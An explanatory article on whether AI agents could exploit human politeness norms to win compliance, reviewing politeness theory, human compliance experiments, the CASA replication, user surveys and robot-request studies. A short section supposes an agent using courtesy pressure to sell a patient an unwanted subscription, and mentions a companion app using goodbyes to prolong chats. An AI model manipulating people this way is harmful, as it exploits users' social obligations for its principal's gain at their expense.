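# Can AI agents exploit human politeness norms to gain compliance?

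## What are politeness norms, and why do they make it hard to refuse?

Politeness norms are the unwritten rules for showing consideration to others in conversation. They cover greetings and thanks, as well as how to ask for a favour and how to turn one down. The details vary between societies, but someone who ignores a question or answers a request with a flat "no" usually comes across as rude.

These norms matter for artificial intelligence because AI agents have begun to make requests of people. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own over several steps, for example by sending messages or making calls. People find it hard to refuse a courteous request from another person, and many are polite to machines as well. An agent might therefore gain compliance, meaning that people do what it asks while free to refuse, because they are used to being polite to each other. Any figure for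 how often that happens should be compared with how often people comply with requests from other people. Social psychologists have measured this since the 1970s, often by sending students to ask strangers for things.

### Face, and the cost of saying no

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed the best-known theory of politeness. They started from the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the public self-image that people protect for themselves and for each other in conversation. They divided it into positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the wish to act freely without others imposing. A remark or action that puts either at risk is called a face-threatening act. Such acts are common in conversation. For example, criticism threatens the listener's positive face, and an order threatens their negative face.

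A request works like a mild order. It presses the listener to do something they were not otherwise going to do. Speakers who want to ask anyway can limit the damage with positive politeness, which plays up the bond between the two people ("You're so good at this, could you take a look?"), or with negative politeness, which plays down the imposition ("Sorry to bother you, would you have a minute?"). They can drop a hint and leave the listener to pick it up. Among close friends, or in an emergency, they can just say what they want. Brown and Levinson proposed that the choice depends on the weight of the act, which they wrote as a sum:

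W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the power the listener has over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition their culture takes the act to be. Speakers use more elaborate wording when the weight is greater. These quantities have no agreed units, and critics dispute whether the theory holds in every culture, so the formula is best read as a claim about which factors affect the weight and in which direction.

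Refusing is also a face-threatening act, which makes requests hard to turn down. It threatens the asker's positive face by suggesting that their need matters little or that they were wrong to ask. The refuser may also look selfish and find the asker less willing to help later. Agreeing takes only the time and trouble of the favour, so when the favour is small, agreeing is often easier, even for somebody who doesn't want to help. Charlotte Rees and Lynn Knight found an example of this in general practice, where patients let a student sit in on their consultation although they would have preferred to see the doctor alone.

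Polite wording, such as "please", an apology, or a hedge, is different from the courtesy obligation, which is the duty the other person feels to answer, help, or soften a refusal because anything else would be rude. Polite wording may strengthen this obligation, but the obligation can arise without it, as when a stranger asks for directions rather bluntly and most people still answer. Polite wording also doesn't always create an obligation, since most people throw out advertising mail however politely it is written.

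Other social pressures also make people comply, but for different reasons than the courtesy obligation. Reciprocity is the duty to return favours. It makes complying a sensible policy because, as the textbook section *Effects of Others' Requests* explains, doing things for others pays off in the long run when they do things for us. Deference to authority depends on the asker's role. In the experiments described in Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974), an experimenter at Yale told people to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, even as this conflicted more and more with their conscience. In the version where they could hear the victim's pleas, 62.5% went on to the maximum, according to a textbook section also called *Obedience to Authority*. Good manners alone don't explain that result. Guilt is harder to separate from courtesy, but it is a judgement that people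 pass on themselves, even without an audience. The courtesy obligation concerns how a refusal will strike the person who asked, so it should weaken when that person has left the room.

### What happens when strangers ask

In the spring of 1972, Stanley Milgram sent ten students into the New York subway to ask seated passengers for their seats (described in Luo, 2004, *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?*). The students had no authority, had done the passengers no favour and gave no reason for asking. They worked in pairs, one asking and one observing, and approached equal numbers of men and women. In the plain version of the request, "Excuse me. May I have your seat?", 68% of the 41 riders asked got up or moved over.

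More elaborate approaches did worse. In one, the student first asked someone posing as a stranger, loudly enough for the rider to hear, whether it would be all right to ask for a seat. In another, the student explained that it was hard to read a book standing up. The rate fell to about 40% in both cases, and to about 50% when the request was made in a written note. Perhaps riders had no answer ready for the plain request, while the overheard conversation gave them time to prepare one and the weak excuse gave them a reason to refuse. The groups were small, so the ranking of the variations may not mean much, but nothing in these figures suggests that extra courtesy helped.

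Some of the 68% may have stood up out of kindness, because they thought the person asking was unwell. When a reporter for The Independent repeated the exercise in London, 14 of 15 people gave up their seats, and one said she had assumed that nobody would ask without really needing to sit down. Some of Milgram's students did look ill. One told Luo that she had felt sick to her stomach and wondered afterwards whether her rider had noticed. Milgram's count does not separate riders who were being kind from those who could not think of a way to say no.

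The students looked ill because asking was so unpleasant. Milgram froze on his own first attempt, and when he finally got a seat he felt "as if I were going to perish". In the four studies of *Why didn't you just ask?* (2010), potential helpers underestimated how much embarrassment keeps others from asking for help. Embarrassment limits how many requests humans make.

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether people even listen to the reason that comes with a request. At a library copying machine in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people just before they put their money in and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which told them nothing they did not know. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had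 fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The shares who agreed were:

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script: they agreed to a favour when it came with a reason, without paying attention to what the reason was. For a large favour, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason, a result that popular retellings tend to omit.

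The famous half of the finding, that an empty reason wins agreement to a small favour, is also weakly supported. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pointed out that the small-favour groups held only 15 or 16 people each. The 33-point gain from the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. The contrast between small and large favours, on which the theory of scripts depends, is also 33 points, with a standard error of 19. Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), ran new studies at copying machines and did not reproduce the original result. In her studies, the content of the reason mattered, and people gave way less often to someone who did not want to wait than to someone who felt sick. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is hard to dispute but much weaker than the lesson most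 readers have taken from the study. The firmest result in the original data is that, across all three wordings, about 83% of people agreed to the small favour and 30% to the large one.

A less famous experiment in the same paper bears directly on polite wording. Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless five-question survey to physicians and to people picked from the Manhattan telephone directory. Some cover letters asked for a reply ("I would appreciate it if you would fill out...") and others ordered one. Across all groups, 15 of the 40 people who got a request replied, as did 13 of the 38 who got an order. Seven of the ten physicians who got a signed request with thanks replied, but that is a small group. Overall, polite wording made almost no difference when the sender was unknown and not there waiting for an answer.

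People who ask for help underestimate how often others will say yes, by as much as 50% according to *If you need help, just ask* (2008). In that paper, Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake, who now publishes as Vanessa Bohns, had participants predict how many people would agree to a direct request for help, then compared the predictions with what happened. Putting people in the role of asker or potential helper was enough to produce the error. In the last of their six studies, they traced it to the social consequences of refusing, which askers tend to overlook. Building on this work, Newark and colleagues suspected that askers are also wrong to give up on someone who has refused once, since that person may find it uncomfortable to refuse again.

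Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, offered a kinder explanation, that askers think others are more selfish than they are and so underestimate how much people like to help. Both explanations fit a request to borrow a phone, but the kinder one fits less easily with a study they mention in which askers asked strangers to vandalise a library book. Again, more people agreed than the askers had expected, and it is hard to believe that all of them were glad to help.

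The pressure to comply depends heavily on how the request is made. Flynn and Lake's participants got less help than they expected when they handed over a questionnaire with a written request on it or signalled their need with a look. *Ask in Person* reports that people who email requests to strangers also overestimate how many will comply. Much of what AI agents send is text, so the high compliance rates from face-to-face studies are the wrong baseline for those messages.

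### Refusing as an accusation

Courtesy can do more harm when people take advice than when they give up a subway seat, because the adviser may profit from a choice that is bad for the person being advised. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired up strangers in Pittsburgh and had one advise the other on which of two dice lotteries to play. Both people could see the prizes, and lottery A was plainly better, with 98% of people in a pilot test preferring it. But some advisers would win something only if the other person chose B. When these advisers kept quiet about their interest, 42% of choosers took B, compared with 76% when the advisers disclosed it.

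The announcement made choosers trust the advice less, but it also made them feel more pressure to help the adviser and left them less pleased with what they had chosen. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because choosers hear "I gain if you pick B" as a request to pick B. Raising the stakes did not help. With prizes worth about two and a half times as much in the better lottery, 30% took B without the announcement and 75% took it with the announcement.

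The same three researchers later described a different pressure, which they named insinuation anxiety, the fear that refusing implies distrust of the asker. Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial and mentions a referral fee. A patient who declines now seems to be hinting that the doctor is corrupt, and may want to avoid that insult even without wishing to raise the doctor's income. In experiments with recorded doctors, mentioning a financial interest like this raised insinuation anxiety, while the wish to help the doctor fell or stayed level, so the two pressures do seem to be distinct. Even so, participants who imagined themselves as the patient said they were no more likely to follow the advice, and in most versions less likely.

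The opposite happened in real encounters on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, where an interviewer offered passengers a choice between $5 in cash and a lottery ticket worth slightly less on average. Without advice, 8% took the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a small bonus, 42% did. The share rose from 15% to 47% among women but did not rise among men. Wanting to help him may have contributed, along with the fear of insulting him.

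Privacy weakens the pressure to help. In a further experiment by Sah and colleagues, 71% of choosers took the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed his financial interest. When the adviser left and they could reconsider, the share fell to 41%. Among people who decided alone from the start, it was 42%. When the adviser had disclosed nothing, 21% took the worse lottery in his presence, and none of those who had followed his advice changed their minds afterwards. The disclosure therefore added 50 points while the adviser was present and 20 after he had gone. The 30-point drop is what one would expect if people had felt obliged to be courteous. The remaining 20 points could reflect guilt, kindness, or the knowledge that the adviser would find out a few days later whether he had been paid.

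It also matters who reveals the conflict of interest. When the adviser disclosed it in person, 77% of choosers took the worse option. When the experimenters disclosed it instead, the share was 60% if choosers knew that the adviser was aware of the disclosure and 43% if they knew that the adviser was unaware. Trust in the advice was about the same in all three groups, so the difference must come from what the adviser would have inferred from a refusal. In the doctor scenarios, patients who learned of the fee from a sheet of paper at reception felt less insinuation anxiety than those who heard about it from the doctor, but more than those who heard nothing.

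### What it would take for a machine to exploit this

In the Pittsburgh lotteries, the adviser exploited the choosers' courtesy, whether or not the adviser meant to. Choosers felt an obligation, it changed their choice, and the adviser gained at their expense. For a machine to do the same, all three conditions would have to hold.

An AI agent can exploit politeness norms only if people feel obliged to be courteous to it. The Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory predicts that they will, because it holds that people automatically apply the social rules of human conversation to machines. But someone who types "please" to a chatbot may still feel nothing about ignoring its next question.

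The obligation would also have to change what people do. Someone can feel awkward and still refuse, or comply for reasons unrelated to manners, like the London passenger who assumed the need was real. High compliance alone is therefore weak evidence of this. Better evidence would be a drop in compliance when people can decline unobserved, as happened in Pittsburgh.

Finally, the result would have to benefit someone else, usually the agent's principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it makes the request), at the expense of the person who complies. An agent that courteously talks a patient into keeping a check-up may be fully using the obligation, but it exploits nobody if the check-up is in the patient's interest. Using the same courtesy to sell the patient an unwanted subscription would meet the condition, whether or not it also fits a definition of manipulation.

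## Do people behave politely towards machines?

Many people are polite to machines, at least in their choice of words. British surveys repeatedly find that about seven in ten users say "please" or "thank you" to AI at least some of the time. It is harder to establish whether they also feel they owe a machine courtesy. The best-known evidence that they do is an experiment from the early 1990s, but the effect had disappeared when a researcher repeated it almost thirty years later with many more people.

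### The computer that praised itself

People who ask for an opinion of their own work usually hear a kinder answer than a third party would. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University used this habit to test whether people are polite to computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. Each student sat at a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The computer then gave a 12-question test and marked the same eight answers right for every student, although the questions had no correct answers. After each question, the screen also showed praise for the computer's own teaching, ending in lines like "this computer performed extremely well", which made it clear that a polite review would be positive.

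The students then rated the sessions on adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "friendly". Ten did this on the computer that had taught them, and ten on an identical computer in another room. The average score on an index out of ten was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Answers given on the same computer also varied less. Nass's team had predicted this too, expecting people who tell white lies to give more uniform answers than people who say what they think.

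The second computer makes this a good test. Both groups could assume that researchers would read their answers, so a wish to please the researchers should have raised both scores equally. The team had also removed almost everything that might make the computer seem human. It had no voice or picture, it called itself "this computer" rather than "I", and its text never mentioned feelings. If students were polite to a machine like that, they would presumably be polite to almost any machine that uses language.

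The experiment became one of the foundations of CASA. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves explained such results by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that showed rich social behaviour was a living creature and usually a person, so people's brains respond to social cues automatically, whatever the source. This is different from anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something non-human. According to CASA, someone can know that a computer has no feelings and still act as if its feelings could be hurt. Reeves and Nass also claimed that the response occurs in everyone and experience with computers does not weaken it.

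### What happened when the experiment was repeated

In 2022 Heyselaar tested that last claim at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original scripts, used a plain desktop computer and recruited 132 people, most in their early twenties. The average rating was 5.7 both for people who answered on the same computer and for those who answered on the other one. The answers varied by about the same amount in both groups.

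The 1.1-point gap in the original study was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an effect of this kind. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The replication had enough participants to rule out an effect much larger than a third of a standard deviation. People may therefore still be somewhat polite to desktop computers, but far less than Nass reported.

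Heyselaar acknowledges that her study was limited because she could not get the original computer model and tested only politeness, while CASA also rests on experiments about other social habits. Her most interesting caveat is that people now tend to assume that all computers are connected, so her participants may have thought the first computer would have access to what they typed into the second. In that case, they might have been polite on both.

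The scores fit this possibility rather well. Both of her averages are close to the 5.6 that Nass's students gave when they were supposedly being polite, and well above the 4.5 they gave when supposedly being honest. But the match is weak evidence, because Dutch students in 2022 may simply have liked the tutor better than Stanford students did in the 1990s. Telling participants that the second computer is offline would be an easy way to test the possibility.

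In 2020 Leichtmann and Nitsch published a conceptual replication, which tested the same idea in a different set-up, with a robot in place of the computer. Their data did not support their hypotheses either, and FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as failed.

### Does the effect wear off?

Heyselaar thinks people treat machines as social actors only while the technology is new. Nass's students used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them, marked them and commented on its own performance was a novelty. She cites similar declines over shorter periods. Children learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching at first, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people chatted for three weeks with a chatbot designed to be a friend, and rated it less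 likeable and less believable with each conversation. If she is right, any tendency to treat today's chatbots and robots as social actors will also fade, perhaps within a generation.

The weak part of this explanation is how she decides what counts as new. People responded socially to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, which she classes as novel, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021, which she classes as familiar. Yet few people in 2003 had much practice talking to chatbots, and robots did not become commonplace between 2016 and 2021. Without a measure of novelty taken before the experiment, the explanation could fit almost any pattern of results.

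Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, accept that the effect may be limited to new technology but argue that chatbots are still new enough for it to apply. They add that chatbots give far richer social cues than desktop computers did. If novelty matters most, politeness should fade as people get used to chatbots, but if the cues matter most, it should last, or even grow as the voices improve.

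Their own experiment gives some support to the idea that people treat chatbots as conversation partners. They showed 327 students in German-speaking countries short scenes with ChatGPT's voice function. In one scene, a student called Hannah asks how long the cafeteria will be open, follows the answer and finds the doors locked. She then says, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot can't know that the doors were locked, and the recorded voice is neutral, but participants tended to expect the chatbot to notice the sarcasm and reply accordingly. People make the same mistake with each other when they forget that a listener lacks information they have. About two-thirds of the students had extensive experience with chatbots, so the mistake is not confined to beginners. But the study had no human listener for comparison, and people who expect a machine to understand a remark may not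 feel obliged to be nice to it.

### How people talk to robots

Questionnaire ratings are an indirect sign of politeness. In *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?*, Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026) recorded what thirteen German speakers said while assembling an IKEA shelf, seven with a robotic arm and six with a human partner. The arm appeared to have a conversational system, but hidden researchers controlled its movements and speech. The team then sorted every remark participants made to get their partner to do or say something.

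| | To the robot arm (327 remarks) | To a person (72 remarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command ("Hold tight") | 63% | 21% |
| Conventional request ("Can you give it to me?") | 15% | 7% |
| Hint or suggestion ("I would say each of us does one side") | 2% | 17% |
| Question that needs an answer ("What should I do now?") | 20% | 56% |

People were three times as likely to give the robot a direct command as a person. Many of these commands used the bare German infinitive, as in "loslassen" ("let go"), the form found on prohibition signs and in recipes. Participants used it 47 times with the robot and never with a person. Coelho and colleagues conclude that people saw the robot arm as a subordinate, in which case Brown and Levinson's formula would predict blunter wording. People may also have kept their commands short because they were unsure how much the robot understood.

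Participants used softening words less often with the robot than with a human partner, at about seven per hundred remarks against 19. Coelho and colleagues take the raw counts as a sign that people partly transfer their manners to robots. Participants used 24 softening words with the robot and 14 with people, and they said "bitte" ("please") seven times to the robot and never to a person. But the robot received more than four times as many remarks. At the rate people used "bitte" with the robot, one or two would have been expected in the human conversations, so finding none means little. With only 13 participants, one unusually curt or courteous person could also shift the figures a good deal.

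Children seem to be more consistently polite. Konrad Maj's team at SWPS University in Warsaw tested whether children would copy a bossy robot, as reported in Science in Poland's *Children treat robots politely regardless of communicative style, Polish researchers find*. The team introduced 251 children aged 7 to 12 to a child-sized humanoid robot that was either polite or commanding. The robot imitated animals and, when an experimenter tried to take a photo, refused either courteously or firmly. Whatever its tone, 70% to 80% of the children used standard polite phrases with it.

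The children most likely answered the robot politely because they had learnt manners long before they met it and used them as they would with any new acquaintance. Younger children were also more likely to think the robot had thoughts and feelings. However, an adult experimenter took part in the scene, and children of that age are often polite because an adult is present. The finding also does not show that the commanding robot had any authority over the children, since answering it politely is different from obeying it.

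### What users report

Most of the evidence on politeness towards chatbots comes from surveys, and the results depend heavily on the wording. In July 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked 1,807 British adults how often they use polite language with virtual assistants, chatbots and other AI tools. 67% said always or sometimes, 10% hardly ever and 14% never. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) reports a similar figure for November 2026 and adds that some users apologise. The questions may have differed, but polite wording has not collapsed as chatbots became familiar, which counts somewhat against the novelty explanation.

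Fewer people report being polite to AI when surveys ask whether they do it consistently. When YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in the summer of 2025, 43% said they regularly say "please" or "thank you", according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) reported that only the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and India had a majority, and that the Emirates had the highest share at 55.5%. Talker Research polled 2,000 American office workers who use AI and found that 86% use the two phrases with it, but only 27% do so every time.

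Rudeness is common as well. A third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to a survey covered in Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026). In another survey, described in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at chatbots out of frustration. But in a survey reported in TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67% of American users said they were always polite to AI. Unless these last two surveys reached very different people, some users who say they are always polite have also sworn at a chatbot. They may be misremembering, or describing themselves as they would like to be.

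Records of real conversations would be better evidence than self-reports, but they are hard to get for the most widely used voice assistants. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, point out that Apple, Amazon and Google do not release what customers say to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Researchers have therefore often written the insults themselves to see how the assistants respond, or asked volunteers to judge invented exchanges, but neither method measures how often real users are rude.

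An older study by De Angeli and Brahnam examined what people typed to Jabberwacky, an early chatbot made for small talk. They found that insults and sexual remarks were more frequent and more aggressive than in conversations between humans, and differed from the curses people direct at a tool that won't work. They concluded that users treated the chatbot as something between an object and a person, and knew that their words would do no harm.

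This complicates CASA. Teasing or humiliating a chatbot is also a social response, since people don't try to embarrass ordinary appliances. So people can treat a machine as a social partner without feeling bound by the courtesy they would owe a human. Still, Jabberwacky was much simpler than current chatbots, and as Lima and Morisseau note, people now talk to each other through much the same chat windows they use for machines. The high rate of abuse may not carry over to an assistant that someone relies on for work.

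### Why saying "please" is not a duty to obey

Most of the reasons people give for being polite to machines have little to do with what a machine might be owed. Some people expect better answers. In Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, 36% said that politeness makes a helpful answer more likely, and around three in ten expected more accuracy or more detail. Others are concerned about their own character. One office worker told Talker Research that they did not want to train themselves to be rude, even to a robot, in case the habit carried over. Among the Americans in TechRadar's report who said they were always polite, 82% said it was simply nice to be polite, and the other 18% were polite in case of an AI uprising.

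These people can be polite to a chatbot without believing that it minds how they speak to it. Most of the British public does not seem to believe this, since Ipsos found that 64% disagree that AI can feel emotion. This does not refute CASA, which is about automatic reactions rather than beliefs. But a survey answer about "please" cannot show that such a reaction exists, because people might use the word out of habit or in the hope of better answers.

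People also thank machines that nobody would feel rude ignoring. In a poll of 1,500 British adults for the greeting-card company Moonpig, 23% said they thank AI tools such as ChatGPT, 26% thank voice assistants and 27% thank their satnav, according to IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026). A driver who thanks a satnav may still ignore its directions. Many respondents also said everyday thanks are often automatic and not heartfelt.

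Some institutions already treat these thanks as waste. KTVZ reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the electricity cost of users' politeness at tens of millions of dollars. Draft guidance for British civil servants advises them not to send a chatbot an extra message just to say thank you, according to InternetUA's *Не дякуйте ШІ* ("Don't thank AI", 2026). It would be strange to advise them against thanking colleagues, who might take offence.

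The more basic problem is that users say "please" when they are making a request, but the obligation to be courteous falls on the person being asked. Asking politely does not make someone reluctant to refuse, just as a diner who says "please" to a waiter can still turn down dessert.

Nass's experiment is more relevant to exploitation because the request came from the computer, and the students had to choose between honesty and tact. But they lost nothing by giving a kind rating. Saying goodbye to a companion app before closing it is a similarly small courtesy, unless the app uses the goodbye to prolong the chat. Better evidence of an obligation strong enough to exploit would be people agreeing to a machine's request for time, effort or money when they would rather refuse.

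## How often do people do what a robot or chatbot asks?

Between about one in five and four in five people do what a machine asks, depending on the experiment. The situation seems to matter a lot. Most students sitting in a laboratory with nothing else to do agree, while most people walking through a university building refuse a robot that only asks for directions. Polite wording makes people think better of the machine, but its effect on compliance is smaller and less certain.

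Few of the machines in these experiments were AI agents. Most were robots that followed a fixed script or that a researcher controlled remotely. The experiments therefore measure how people respond when a request seems to come from a machine. They provide less evidence about how well an agent could choose whom to ask and how to ask them.

### A table with a questionnaire

*A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether students would do a large favour for a service table on wheels by answering 300 questions for nothing. Each of the 44 students did a ten-minute computer task, heard that the experiment was over, and stayed in an armchair while the researcher went to fetch the approval for their course credits. The table then drove in, carrying a tablet with an invitation to fill in the form voluntarily, and stopped just over a metre away. It had no face and did not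 speak. A researcher watching by camera steered it with a game controller.

The table was 95 cm tall for 22 students and 132 cm tall for another 22. Seventeen students picked up the tablet from the short table and 15 from the tall one. They could stop after every 25 questions, and most did so before the end. Counting those who answered none, students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one. That difference is only just statistically significant, and the difference in how many picked up the tablet could easily be due to chance. If the effect of height is real, it is the opposite of the effect among people, who tend to comply more with taller askers. Students felt more uncomfortable with the tall table, which may be why they stopped sooner.

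Nearly three-quarters of the students started a tedious task for a robot that never spoke. It is unclear whether they felt strongly obliged to be polite, because the experiment had no comparison group in which a person asked, or in which the tablet lay on an ordinary table. The students had to wait for their credits anyway, and the researcher came back only after the robot had left. In interviews, they said they had wanted to help or were curious. One explained, "I figured it's a robot with a tablet that's asking questions, so why not". Another said it was fun at first, but then she'd had enough. People who had felt unable to refuse would presumably have found it harder to stop halfway.

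### Does it matter how politely the machine asks?

Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, compared a polite request with an order. They showed 335 adults online videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone waiting for a small lift with heavy shopping. A humanoid delivery robot arrives, and the lift has room for only one of them. Participants chose who should go first, and whenever they chose the robot, they had to wait 30 seconds in front of their screens.

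They made this choice once with a silent robot and once with a robot that spoke. It either asked politely ("Would you please let me go first?") or gave an order ("Let me go first!"), and in both cases it added that the food would get cold. Beforehand, the researchers told some participants that the robot's programming gave priority to humans, and told others that it would not always do so. These are the shares who said they would let the robot go first, before and after it spoke:

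| What participants expected and saw | Polite request | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the robot to wait, and it did | 38% → 68% | 34% → 50% |
| Expected the robot to wait, but it went first | 34% → 62% | 34% → 56% |
| Expected the robot to go first, and it did | 48% → 83% | 40% → 65% |

The share rose most when the robot spoke, from 38% to 64% on average. Some of that rise may be due to the reason the robot gave, which it couldn't give when silent, and some to practice, since the silent round always came first.

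The polite request did better than the order in all three rows. Babel and colleagues tested each row separately, found no significant difference, and concluded that politeness made the robot more acceptable but no more effective. That may be too strict, because averaged over the rows, 71% complied with the polite request and 57% with the order, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. However, the people who heard the polite request were already four points more willing before the robot spoke. The remaining ten points could be a real but modest effect of politeness.

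The highest figure, 83%, is the least convincing measure of compliance, because these participants had reason to doubt that they could refuse. They knew the robot might not give way, and in the silent round they had watched it go ahead of them. Some who said they would let it go first may only have been predicting what would happen.

People who heard the order trusted the robot less and reported more reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom feels restricted, but more than half of them still said they would give way. All of these figures are stated intentions, and it is easier to say one would give way to a robot in a video than to do so while carrying real shopping.

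Virtual reality experiments come a little closer to a real encounter. In one, 57 people were doing a sorting task when a household robot asked them to step aside so that it could clean. The robot asked politely, gave an order or pointed out a benefit of moving, and if the person didn't move, it tried another of these approaches. Roughly 40% to 60% moved, and no combination of approaches worked reliably better than the others. However, with about eight people per combination, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

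In interviews afterwards, 61% of participants considered their own task more important than the robot's, and only 6% gave the way the robot had asked as the reason for their decision. One woman, who had moved after the robot followed a polite request with an order, explained that it seemed determined: "Otherwise, he'll keep bugging me for another five minutes." She gave in to avoid being pestered rather than to avoid being rude.

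Other experiments suggest that people can find a request more acceptable without being more likely to comply. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) tested fifteen ways a cleaning robot could get people to move, including humour, thanks, appeals to empathy, commands and threats. Online, 61 people responded to a robot in a train station and 93 to one at home. Friendly and neutral approaches worked better than negative ones, and commands and threats sometimes provoked reactance and fear. In the station scenario, politeness and trust predicted how acceptable people found an approach, but the balance of power they perceived between themselves and the robot predicted whether they complied.

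The earlier findings on polite robots that Babel and colleagues review are mixed. In some experiments, people complied more with a polite robot, but others found that politeness had no effect on whether people followed a robot's health advice. In a guessing game with 200 people, a pair of small humanoid robots tried ten persuasion strategies, including a threat. None was more persuasive than the rest, though people disliked the threat most.

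The best evidence that polite wording works comes from repeated encounters. In *It Will Not Take Long!* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2022), 103 people dealt with a household robot six times over two online sessions. The robot appealed to them, gave an order or played down the size of the request, and it either thanked people who complied or did not. Playing down the request and then thanking people worked best. It was the only approach for which people said they would comply with the robot about as often as with a member of their household.

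Brown and Levinson class playing down an imposition as negative politeness, so this result fits their theory. But the thanks came after people had complied, so thanking them could affect only their response to later requests. The thanks may have worked as a reward, like praise in training, without making anyone feel obliged.

Vasant Srinivasan and Leila Takayama tested politeness theory on robots more directly in *Help Me Please* (2016). They showed 354 people videos of a robot asking for help and varied the politeness strategy, the size of the favour, the robot's status and how familiar it was. People's willingness to help largely matched the theory's predictions. As in the lift experiment, however, participants only reported what they would do and did not have to do it.

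### Robots that give orders

Human authority figures can get very high compliance, as Milgram's shock experiments showed, but robots seem to gain little from claiming authority. Faber and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat in which people were more willing to follow a robot presented as a peer than one presented as an authority figure.

Brown and Levinson's formula offers an explanation, since it calls for speakers with less power to be more polite. Most participants in the lift experiment saw the robot as a machine, an assistant, a tool or a servant. An order from a robot seen this way is out of place, unlike an order from a manager.

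The lift experiment seems to point the other way, since people gave way most often to a robot that they expected to be dominant. But that robot had no authority over them and was just likely to get into the lift first. People can yield to a machine that won't move aside, as they do to a reversing lorry, without accepting that it has any right to give them orders.

A robot's manner can also affect how people respond, even when its words stay the same. Faber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded better to a request for donations when the robot used appropriate eye contact and facial expressions. In another, people asked by a robot to evacuate did so sooner when it seemed nervous and afraid. The robot's fear probably worked by making the danger seem real, so that result is more about information than manners.

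### Making one request after another

Salespeople and fundraisers often get people to comply by making two requests in a row. With the foot-in-the-door technique, they make a small request first so that people are more likely to grant a larger one. With the door-in-the-face technique, they start with a large request they expect people to refuse, so that a smaller one looks like a concession.

Robots and chatbots seem to get more compliance if they make a small request before a larger one, which is known as the foot-in-the-door technique. Lee and Liang (2019) found a strong effect with a robot, regardless of how credible people found it, according to *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023). In a randomised online experiment, Martin Adam, Michael Wessel and Alexander Benlian found that users of a customer-service chatbot were more likely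 to give feedback on the service if the chatbot had first made a smaller request (*AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, 2021). Users were also more likely to give feedback if the chatbot used more human-like language.

The usual explanation for the foot-in-the-door effect is that people want to be consistent. After helping once, they see themselves as helpful and act accordingly. This does not require them to care what the asker thinks, so the effect could be just as strong when the asker is a machine they feel no obligation to.

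The door-in-the-face technique should be a better test of courtesy, because it depends on people feeling that they owe the asker something for backing down. Büttner and colleagues tried it with a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany. Two researchers invited passers-by to talk to the robot and then moved away. In one version, the robot asked 53 people to spend two hours a week for the next two years helping international students get to know German culture. If they said no, it asked them to help at one two-hour event. In the other, it asked 49 people only about the single event.

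The results looked quite unlike those of earlier experiments with human askers:

| | Robot | Human askers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the large request | 25% | 0–8% |
| Agreed to the small request after refusing the large one | 23% | 45–54% |
| Agreed to the small request when asked only that | 51% | 17–33% |

Of the people first asked for the two-year commitment, 42% agreed to either that or the single event, compared with 51% of those asked only about the single event, a difference that could be chance. People who refused the two-year commitment agreed to the single event less than half as often as those asked only about the event. But that comparison leaves out the quarter of the first group who had already agreed to the two years, most of whom would probably have agreed to one event as well. Büttner and colleagues therefore conclude only that they found no evidence that the technique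 works for robots.

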